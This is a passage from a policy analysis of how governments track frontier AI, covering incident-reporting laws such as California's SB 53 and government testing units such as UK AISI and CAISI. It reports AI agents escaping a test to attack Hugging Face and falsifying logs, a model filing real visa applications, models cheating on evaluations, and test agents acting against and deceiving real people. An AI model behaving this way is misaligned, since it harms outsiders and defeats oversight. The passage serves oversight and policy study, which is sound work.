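An agency that starts a review on its own initiative can also stop it. The CMA's missing autumn 2024 update is the clearest case. Monitoring AI also competes with the agency's other work for money and staff time. The CMA's *Annual Plan 2026 to 2027* (2026) describes a strategy centred on economic growth and household prosperity, in line with a government steer, and a general review of AI may not be a high priority under that strategy. Such political pressure affects every method, not only reviews.

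A government can order an agency to update its review, as Australia's Treasurer did in 2020. The competition regulator, the ACCC, completed all ten reports. But the Treasurer's direction also listed the services to examine, and generative AI was not one of them. A minister could avoid this problem by setting the publication dates and letting the agency choose the subjects.

Defenders of the British approach could also point out that a first version keeps some value even if no second one follows. CMA staff were still relying on the six principles in 2026. But this defence works better for principles than for facts. Readers expect a provisional document to be corrected, so they may assume that an old statement still holds because nobody has changed it. An agency that abandons a review should say so on the document.

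### Whether anyone can compare the versions

Officials tend to change their questions between versions, which makes it hard to track developments over time. In the box for March 2025, the ACCC named OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Adobe and Meta as the most prominent companies in AI products for users. The December box next to it has no such list, so readers cannot tell whether Adobe was still among them. The CMA redrew its diagram of the industry after seven months, and the JFTC deliberately made its second text more selective than its first.

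Some of these changes are improvements. The CMA separated the release of models from their use in products because it understood the industry better, and keeping the old diagram for consistency would have been a mistake. But an agency can hold a few measurements fixed and let the rest change. The CMA partly did this by using figures from organisations that repeat their surveys. Its estimate that about 15 per cent of British businesses were using AI, for example, came from the 98th wave of a survey by the Office for National Statistics, so anyone can update it without waiting for the CMA. Japan's side-by-side layout also helps, and it adds only a few pages.

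### Whether people will keep answering

Every new version can mean another round of questions, often to the same companies and charities. The law firm Clifford Chance, in *Final DPSI report and future for digital platforms in Australia* (2025), puts public submissions to the Australian inquiry at around 293, or about 29 per report. The CMA consulted more than 70 parties for its first report and smaller groups for the update. Neither figure proves that people were tired of answering, and the CMA chose whom to meet and asked narrower questions the second time. The JFTC's 712 responses came from its first call for comments, when the subject was fresh, so its second call will be a better test of whether people tire of responding.

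The burden of replying probably falls more heavily on smaller groups. Google and Microsoft employ people to answer regulators, while a start-up or a consumer group may have to take someone off other work. If smaller groups stop replying, each new version of the review will rely a little more on the views of the largest firms, and the agency may not notice because it will still receive many pages of responses.

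Agencies can reduce the burden by asking less often. The ACCC wrote its snapshot without a consultation, and the Japanese and British online forms let people write in when they have something to report. But published sources on AI consist largely of what companies choose to announce, and people with a complaint are more likely than satisfied customers to fill in a form. A sensible routine would be to update from published sources and forms most of the time and hold a full consultation for every second or third version.

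## The case for regular reporting by developers

In a consultation, officials learn only what companies and the public decide to send them, whereas under a standing reporting duty the law lists what companies have to send.

The main argument for requiring developers to report regularly is that they are usually the first to see what a new model can do and how it misbehaves, because they work with it for weeks or months before anyone outside can use it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability.

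A legal duty to report also keeps developers from being at a disadvantage when they are honest about failures. When KQED published its article, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had disclosed a model escaping from its test environment. KQED noted that Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others might have had incidents they had not disclosed. As long as disclosure is voluntary, companies that admit failures get bad publicity, while those that stay silent look safer. A reporting requirement for all developers makes it illegal to stay silent about a serious incident.

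Reporting is also cheap for governments. An agency needs people who can read the reports and ask good questions, but it does not need its own laboratory.

### A federal rule that lasted a year

By 2023 researchers were calling for developers to report to governments. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* introduces a paper led by Noam Kolt of the University of Toronto, which argued that developers have "significant access" to up-to-date information that policymakers lack. Kolt and his co-authors wanted companies to share safety-critical information with government, other companies and civil society. They expected that developers would then manage risks better and officials would write more targeted rules.

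The United States first tried this through an executive order that President Biden issued on 30 October 2023. In January 2024, his administration began using the Defense Production Act to require developers to hand over their safety test results (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). The Act is a Cold War law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence.

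President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, ending the reporting scheme after about a year. A duty that one president creates by order can be cancelled by the next. But most state bills on frontier AI still use the order's threshold for defining the most advanced models, which is based on the computing power used to train them, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

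### What California requires

California's legislature passed a strict bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have required developers to undergo annual outside audits, be able to shut their models down and report incidents within 72 hours. A year later he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

The law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (LegiScan, 2025), applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Computing used to refine the model later also counts. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, but only large ones must publish a safety framework and send the state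 summaries of risk.

Outsiders cannot easily tell which developers are covered. CSIS cites the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 was tracking only three models above the threshold, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The real number may well be higher, because outsiders have to estimate how much computing a developer used. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to change these definitions, and must consider whether outsiders could check who falls under them.

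Some of the information goes directly to the public. A large developer must publish its safety framework, review it every year and explain any major change within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

Other information goes only to the state. Large developers must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. This requirement is unusual because it covers models that the public may never see. The summaries are due every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer sets and communicates in writing. At the pace Bengio and colleagues reported in October 2025, the length of task that an agent can complete would grow by about 60 per cent between quarterly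 summaries.

Incidents have a shorter deadline. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law counts four things as critical safety incidents:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result
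- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model and a person dies or is injured
- a model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control.

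The incident report is short and gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether the company was using the model internally. Members of the public can file reports through the same portal, which Cal OES, the emergency services office, describes in *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Cal OES must review reports from developers but need not review those from the public.

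Citizens cannot obtain these confidential documents under California's public records law. Cal OES may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027 it must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised totals. The law does not explicitly require Cal OES to publish the report.

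Only the state's attorney general can sue over breaches, and only large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation. Fines that size would hardly deter a company like OpenAI, which is reportedly valued at $1.25 trillion. The publicity from a lawsuit probably matters more.

### A hack that nobody had to report

The Hugging Face intrusion was the first big test of SB 53, and the law did not require OpenAI to report it. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Officials learned the details from OpenAI's own announcements and from outside investigators the company chose to let in.

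Snow's reading follows from the definitions. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far less than $1 billion. The agents had escaped their developer's control, but under SB 53 that counts only if someone is hurt.

There was perhaps an argument for reporting under the fourth category. The agents had faked parts of their activity logs, and the exception for tests may not have applied, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception. But the state would still have had to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and a company deciding for itself whether to report would be tempted to conclude that it did not.

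The law missed other cases too. Mission Local lists incidents in which models from Anthropic and Meta got into other organisations' systems, and one in May in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. The public learned about the German incident from Reuters. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes the bill Newsom vetoed would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

It is also uncertain whether companies are following the rules that do apply. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards its own framework required, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI denied breaking the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

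*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), still describes the law as a critical first step. It presents the law as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies get the means to check their claims. Singer and colleagues expect early choices, such as which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports, to shape California's approach for years. They also concede that the state must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. The writers are well informed but not detached, as one has joined Cal OES and another Anthropic since working on the report.

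Eight days after that report came out, the state published recommendations, which are not yet law, to fix some of the gaps. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would widen incident reporting, let the state order a shutdown in an emergency and require independent testing during training, development and deployment.

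### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version covers the same kind of developer as SB 53 does. Illinois approved a similar law, S.B. 315, in 2026. The European Union has a code of practice that developers can sign to show how they meet the EU's AI Act. The main differences, as CSIS described them in June 2026, are these:

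| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Where lives are at risk | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | 10 days after a death |
| Outside evaluation | Optional | Optional | Required | Required, with exceptions |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes | Mostly through a separate EU directive |

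What counts as an incident matters more than how quickly a company must report it, so New York's shorter deadline is a smaller advantage than it seems. All three state laws set the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Illinois's requirement for outside evaluation is more significant, because someone other than the developer has to look at the model.

The EU code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, with a five-day deadline, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably count. The EU covers more models as well, because its strictest duties start at 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a tenth of the American threshold, and officials can add smaller models they consider dangerous. Epoch AI was tracking about 15 models between the two thresholds in May 2026.

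Under the AI Act, the European Commission can also require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over its technical documentation and any further information needed to check compliance. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider that ignores such a request or gives false information, up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power to request information resembles a permanent version of the FTC's Section 6(b) orders, though the Commission can use it only to check compliance with the AI Act.

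Lawmakers who write reporting duties have to guess what will matter. California's legislators guessed that the danger would appear as deaths and enormous damage. The power to demand more information makes up for this weakness, because officials can use it to ask about kinds of incidents that lawmakers did not predict.

### The federal instruction of October 2026

Federal officials returned to compulsory reporting after a set of embarrassing incidents. On 8 October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but went to the real one when the copy failed to load. Another Anthropic model had sent a false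 tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police.

The Super Intelligence Force, a task force due to report to the President in February 2027, responded the next day. Its leaders told Axios in a statement that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that the process was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) observed in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the administration's approach had until then been voluntary, at least in name.

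The legal basis for this instruction is weak. The statement cites no statute, does not define an incident and sets no penalty. It mentions a memorandum of understanding between the government and the leading developers, which may be what the Force meant by the companies' "obligations". Such memoranda are often impossible to enforce in court. The Force has other ways to press a company, since one of its leaders runs the FTC and another is a senior Pentagon official. But a company could reasonably question whether keeping an incident quiet would break any law.

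A week later, at its first formal meeting, the Force asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon official, to design a reporting process. The following day three federal agencies that deal with technical standards and cybersecurity published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. Its definition of an incident is better than California's. According to Hoefer, a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or safeguards its operator had set. The definition includes incidents that affect nobody outside the company, but excludes those that begin with an outsider manipulating the model.

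The visa applications and the attack on Hugging Face both seem to fit this definition of an incident. The agencies also set up channels for reporting near misses, events that could easily have become incidents. They want developers to keep tamper-proof logs, find the root cause of an incident and strengthen their controls before restarting a system.

California's reporting duty is binding, but its definition of an incident is too narrow to cover the year's most important one. The federal government has a suitable definition but no clear means of enforcing it. SB 53 provides a way to combine the binding duty with the federal definition. Cal OES can designate a federal law or guidance document as a substitute for its own incident rules if the federal reporting standards are at least as strict. A developer that chose the federal route would break California law if it failed to meet the federal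 standard. It is unclear whether the October guidance is specific enough to qualify, and no developer would have to choose the federal route.

### Whether developers know enough to report

Bronwyn Howell raised a more basic objection two years earlier in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?* (2024). She began with the familiar problem that companies know far more than the officials who oversee them. She argued that AI adds another, because even the people building the systems are still discovering what they can do. She used the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, which people can measure, and uncertainty, which they cannot. In her view, both the EU's AI Act and Biden's executive order assumed that developers could identify the risks of their systems and plan for them. The documents these rules require may then look precise when the outcomes are still unpredictable.

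The incidents of 2026 support her to a degree. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected it to its own test. Anthropic's false tip reached the Philadelphia police in July, but the company did not notice until late September. In both cases the affected organisation had evidence before the developer understood what had happened.

Her argument is much stronger against risk assessments than against incident reports. To write a quarterly summary of catastrophic risk, a company must estimate something that may be impossible to estimate, and officials should read the result as informed opinion. An incident report only records what happened, so a developer can report that a model broke out of its test environment without knowing why. If enough developers report such events, officials can start to count how often they happen and learn which safeguards stop them, which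 turns some of the uncertainty Howell describes into measurable risk.

Howell is right about detection, though. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its models badly will discover and report few incidents. Anthropic told the authorities about the Philadelphia tip within about two weeks of finding it, but by then the event was more than two months old. A duty to keep and review logs would help more than a shorter deadline.

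Governments can also collect reports from other people. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes users and victims among the possible sources of information. California's portal accepts their reports, but a company in Hugging Face's position often won't know at first that an AI model attacked it, or whose model it was.

### Cost

R Street, a think tank that favours limited government, put New York's law on a list of the ten worst kinds of AI legislation. It warned of "mountains of paperwork" and unclear reporting requirements.

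The paperwork under SB 53 is modest. The incident form has four items, and a developer can meet the publication rules with the technical document it already releases alongside a new model. Only companies with more than $500 million in revenue have to send risk summaries, and most of them were already publishing safety frameworks before the law required it. The largest firms seem to find the burden tolerable. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the Hugging Face attack, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*. However, a large company may welcome rules that are harder for its smaller rivals to meet.

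The complaint about unclear requirements is fairer. A developer that operates in California, New York and Europe will have to judge one event against three definitions and several deadlines, possibly in the middle of an emergency. A single federal standard would solve this, and the Trump administration wants Congress to override the state laws. If Congress does so without creating a federal reporting duty, developers will have less compliance work, but governments will also get less information.

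### Thin reports that outsiders cannot check

A duty to report helps only if the reports are informative. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the California law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would have to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. California can fine developers for ignoring the safety frameworks they write for themselves, which gives them a reason to promise less. Developers must also send summaries of "any assessment" of risk from internal use, so a company that does few assessments has little to report.

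SB 53 has some protection against this. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. They also may not punish employees who warn the authorities of a serious danger, and an employer that punishes such an employee has to prove it had independent reasons. But this whistleblower protection covers only staff whose job is to manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

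Outside checks are the better answer. Illinois requires outside evaluation, and California has recently passed laws to set up independent verification organisations and register AI auditors. A company is less likely to leave out an awkward result if an outside evaluator has seen it too, though these checks would not make every report accurate.

Secrecy is harder to fix because it serves a purpose. Hoefer notes that a candid report may record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is as useful to someone suing the company as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. If every report were public, lawyers would write them and they would contain very little. California's legislators also worried that details could help attackers. But confidentiality does not guarantee candour, because the attorney general, who can sue over violations, may also see the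 reports.

The drawback is that outsiders have to trust Cal OES to read the reports properly. Its annual totals will not help them much, because the office may have to remove as much identifying detail as FTC staff did. If the definitions stay as they are, the first report could also accurately record no critical safety incidents in 2026, even though AI agents broke out of a test and attacked another company that year.

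## The case for government testing units

A government that doubts what developers report can test their models itself. Whittlestone and Clark argued for this in 2021 as part of their case for continuous monitoring. One of their reasons was that companies keep updating AI systems after release, so a system that passes a test may fail the same test a few months later.

Whittlestone and Clark's main example was face recognition. Gender Shades was a one-off audit, but in 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested more than a hundred systems and published an extra 1,200 pages of technical analysis. Whittlestone and Clark wanted tests like these to run continuously, with governments doing the core of the work in-house. Officials could then measure what policymakers needed to know, and the civil service would gain people who understood the technology.

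They assumed that government testers would see only what an ordinary customer could buy. That made sense for face recognition, where the harm came from products already on sale, but it makes less sense for a model that can break into computer networks. A government that waits for such a model's release learns what it can do at the same time as attackers. Testing units now ask developers for models before release. When Britain published its first large set of test results in December 2025, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the country was learning to understand these systems "as they evolve, not after the fact", according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

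### How the British institute works

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) cannot test every model. Under its earlier name, it said it chose models by how dangerous they were likely to be (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It judged this from rough indicators, such as the computing power used in training and how widely the developer would make the model available.

The staff test models for hacking skills, knowledge of chemistry and biology, and the ability to work without supervision. They also check how hard it is to get past a developer's safeguards and study how chatbots affect their users. They can start with questions or small tasks that a computer marks, which shows them where to look more closely. Experts then probe the model by hand or give it a longer job, such as attacking a simulated company network.

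For some risks, the staff run trials with people. In one, they asked non-experts to write a laboratory plan for recovering a virus. Those using AI had 4.7 times higher odds of writing a workable plan than those using only the internet. A trial like this costs more than testing a model with a set of questions, but it measures how much the model helps a person, which an exam score does not.

AISI gets access to models under voluntary agreements with the major developers, according to Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*. AISI's blog lists collaborations with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Staff use the models through a programming interface, sometimes before the public can. Some developers also supply a version with different safeguards, so staff can measure what the model could do for someone who got past the public version's safeguards.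 Staff often cannot retrain a model for a task, as a determined attacker might, so they think their results may understate what the model can do.

AISI published only a small part of its work in its first two years. It mostly shared results within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) states that developers use the findings to strengthen their safeguards, and that the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies work with AISI on the threats. AISI keeps the details of its methods secret so that nobody can manipulate the tests. It is not a regulator, and developers decide whether to release their models.

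Outsiders have to take much of AISI's testing on trust because it doesn't publish every weakness it finds. But if it did, developers would probably share fewer unreleased models. The private channel also lets state testers use information that independent researchers don't have. AISI gives this as a reason for governments to run their own tests, since a state body can draw on national security expertise to design them.

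### Two years of results in one report

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers tests of more than 30 models since November 2023. Because staff tested successive models on similar tasks, they could show how the models' abilities changed.

| What AISI tested | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks suited to a worker in the first years of the job | 9% completed (late 2023) | 50% completed |
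| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% completed (late 2023) | Over 40% completed |
| Simplified tests of whether a model can copy itself to other computers | 5% success (2023) | 60% success |
| Open-ended biology questions | About 40% below PhD-level experts (2022) | About 60% above them |

In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete cyber tasks meant for people with more than ten years' experience. The length of the cyber tasks that models could finish was doubling roughly every eight months.

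Government testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. But with two models released six months apart, experts needed about 40 times as much effort to get past the newer model's safeguards against biological misuse as the older one's. Officials deciding whether to regulate need to know that safeguards can improve as well as fail, and they would find that hard to accept from a developer's announcement.

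The report does not name the companies or models behind its results, so a reader can see that AI as a whole is improving quickly but not which developer has weak safeguards. AISI also warned that success in a controlled test may not carry over to the real world. In the tests of self-copying, for example, models did well at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled with the later ones.

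### What repeated tests added in 2026

In February 2026, AISI staff estimated internally that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a shorter doubling time than the earlier figure of eight months. Task length grows almost sixfold in a year if it doubles every 4.7 months, compared with less than threefold if it doubles every eight.

AISI published the new estimate in May, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. By then two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had done much better than either trend predicted. Officials with access to AISI's internal work could have known about the faster trend in February, but the public had only the December figure until May.

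AISI first estimates how long each task in a set would take a human expert. It timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, that was 16 minutes.

Two results support the estimated doubling time of 4.7 months. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out, and results from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, implied a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks. But the newest models had reached the limit of what the test could measure. Only six of AISI's tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. A testing unit therefore has to keep writing harder tests, and each new test makes old and new results harder to compare.

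### How much computing a test allows

The May estimate depended on AISI's own limit of 2.5 million tokens per task for each model. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so the limit restricted how much work a model could do. Staff kept it low so that they could compare old models with new ones. Without the limit, the best models succeeded so often that staff could not calculate a task length.

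By July, AISI's researchers had measured how much more models could do with a higher limit. For *More compute, more capability*, they gave models different amounts of computing on the same tasks. When they raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of task that the best models could complete rose from roughly two hours to 14. No model finished AISI's simulated attack on a company network with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

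The lower token limit also made progress look slower, because newer models make better use of extra computing. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the same were true of the whole period since late 2024, the doubling time would be about three months instead of 4.7, though this is only a rough guide because the two estimates cover different periods.

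An official worried about a well-funded attacker should use the results from the larger computing budget, because such an attacker can afford it. The small budget is still useful for comparing models over time. AISI now tests models at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks, and reports how the results change with the budget.

### The gap between open and closed models

In December 2025 AISI could say only that openly available models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones, based on outside data on general ability. The following July it published its own cyber comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which is the source of the four-to-seven-month gap. The earlier figure of six to ten months came from internal tests that the public had not seen. Clark (2026) reported the result in his newsletter, *Import AI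 465*, five years after he and Whittlestone had asked governments to produce this kind of measurement.

The range of four to seven months comes from two tests. GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on short cyber tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treated the second result as weaker evidence because it had only a few simulated networks to test on.

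Its staff also reported that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models used for comparison, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open Chinese model, though that model did not get as far. Safeguards hardly interfered with the tests, and anyone who downloads an open model can try to remove them. Officials can use these findings to estimate when a skill will become widely available and how much it will cost.

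American testers put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. AISI's short cyber tasks put it five months behind. The American figure combines several kinds of ability, while the British one covers only hacking, so anyone quoting a gap in months should say what the testers measured.

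### The American centre and Kimi K3

The American testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. By October 2026 the centre had been renamed, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) abbreviates the new name to CAISSI. FedScoop reported that Scale AI, a private company, had worked with the centre on a test to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry.

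In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before release. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, and experts from across government can take part, in classified facilities if necessary. The agreements are voluntary. The White House framework for testing models is also voluntary, and officials finalised it in August but have not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

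CAISI doesn't need an agreement to test a model that anyone can download. Since 2025 it has published evaluations of Chinese models. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. That November it described Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking as the most capable Chinese model at the time, though only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model. NIST lists 2026 assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. The public can therefore follow the progress of Chinese models more easily than that of unreleased American ones.

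Moonshot released its next major model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026 and said that it would make the weights available to download by 27 July. The British and American units, UK AISI and CAISI, tested the model together and published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. Governments and companies therefore had an independent estimate of the model's hacking ability four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights.

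In one of the testers' two main exercises, models tried to turn 41 recent flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running the attacker's own code on the target, while the best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The other exercise was a simulated attack on a company network in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, three months after two closed models became the first to do so in April 2026. Kimi K3 was then about to become freely available. However, the network had no defenders, and the testers had given the model its initial access.

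The two units labelled the work preliminary. They could run only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on a single test. They updated the document on 12 August.

A study commissioned on 16 July could hardly have produced this in a week. The testers were fast because they had done the same work repeatedly, and they already had the simulated network and results from earlier models to compare with Kimi K3's.

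### Models that cheat

A low computing limit makes models look weaker than they are, but cheating can make them look stronger. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, analyses how often models break the rules of a cyber test to take a shortcut to the result. Every model in the analysis tried to cheat at least some of the time. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones, so AISI's staff think that how a developer trains a model affects cheating more than the model's ability does.

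Asking models about cheating does not solve the problem, because they described it as wrong less than half the time when staff asked. A second AI system can flag suspicious behaviour, but it misses some cases, so staff also read test records by hand before publishing results on a model's abilities. They believe that undetected cheating has not inflated those results, but they cannot be certain.

Checking takes time, and AISI's staff worry that faster releases will leave evaluators without enough of it. In the worst case, cheating makes a result unusable. The staff cite METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, as one that cheating significantly affected. Cheating and computing limits cause errors in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect those errors to cancel out.

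Developers face the same problem when they test their own models, and they have less reason to look for errors that make a model look more capable than it is. AISI gains nothing from such errors, which is a good argument for having government staff read the records themselves instead of accepting a developer's score.

### A test that reached real people

A week later, on 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the institute's systems. Staff discovered that some of the AI agents in one of AISI's own cyber tests had been acting against real people and organisations on the open internet, and had tried to deceive some of them. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff had run the exercise 122 times with seven models, and in ten of those runs agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions.

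Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. The Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, although one agent was responsible for most of the activity. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. In the most serious case, though, a person noticed what the agent was doing and stopped it, and AISI admitted that the margin was sometimes narrow.

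The agents had not escaped. Staff had given them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, both common practice in testing. In some runs, a mistake made the task look impossible by the intended route, which may have pushed the agents towards other methods. But some agents behaved this way even when the task was set up correctly.

AISI had some warning before the unauthorised actions began on 25 July. On 21 July it published an analysis of cheating, which described a model that had tried to get into the institute's testing systems from the internet. By 22 July OpenAI had admitted that the attack on Hugging Face came from one of its own security tests. AISI acknowledged that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

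The institute's staff stopped the tests and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, and disabled their colleagues' access to the most capable models. They informed the affected parties and worked with GitHub, the software platform involved, to remove what the agents had left behind. They also planned an independent review by METR, though the two organisations had not yet settled its scope, and began searching old tests for similar behaviour.

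AISI also now requires staff to justify giving a model internet access, which used to be the default in cyber tests. It is introducing systems that monitor each test as it runs and can block actions outside the test's scope, as well as extra checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. On 1 October it published an update on its security changes and the work still to do, and on 23 October it published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

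The attack on Hugging Face is a real argument against government testing units. To measure the worst a model can do, staff have to remove some of the protections that would stop it, so the government takes on the risk of an accident. Leaving the tests to developers would not remove the risk, since the attack came from a developer's test. A safer response is to keep the most dangerous tests off the open internet, even if the results become a little less realistic.

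The testing also had some benefit. Officials learned at first hand that a model could behave this way, and AISI published the number of runs, the names of the models and its own mistakes. The FTC could not give that much detail about the companies in its partnerships study. But AISI cannot yet say how likely the behaviour is outside a test, or whether the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

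### Technologists in competition agencies

Competition agencies have also hired technical staff, usually for a different purpose. The OECD compares their new data units to the economics units that many agencies set up in past decades. In Britain, the CMA's *The technology-led transformation of competition and consumer agencies* (2022) describes a unit that includes data scientists, engineers, behavioural scientists and digital forensics specialists. The CMA (2023) wrote in a recruitment post that one of the unit's teams advises on investigations and studies how new technologies will affect consumers and markets.

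The FTC set up a similar Office of Technology in 2023 to support its investigations and advise on policy. Twenty-four competition authorities have since signed the International Competition Network's statement *Building Digital Capacity to Strengthen and Support Law Enforcement Agencies*, which recommends hiring software and hardware engineers, product managers and designers, or working with universities to get the same skills.

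These teams can test AI too, but mostly in the way that Whittlestone and Clark first proposed. For example, the French competition authority's staff needed neither a developer's permission nor an unreleased model for their shopping experiment. Such a test can show which shops an assistant relies on, but not whether a model is dangerous. An agency could repeat it every few months at little cost.

Technical staff also improve the other ways an agency gathers evidence. An engineer can tell a lawyer which records a company is likely to keep, so that the lawyer asks for the right ones in a compulsory order. The engineer can also read a developer's incident report and notice when the explanation doesn't fit the facts. Agencies that rely on documents may need technologists as much as agencies that run tests do.

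## How current and how accurate the results have been

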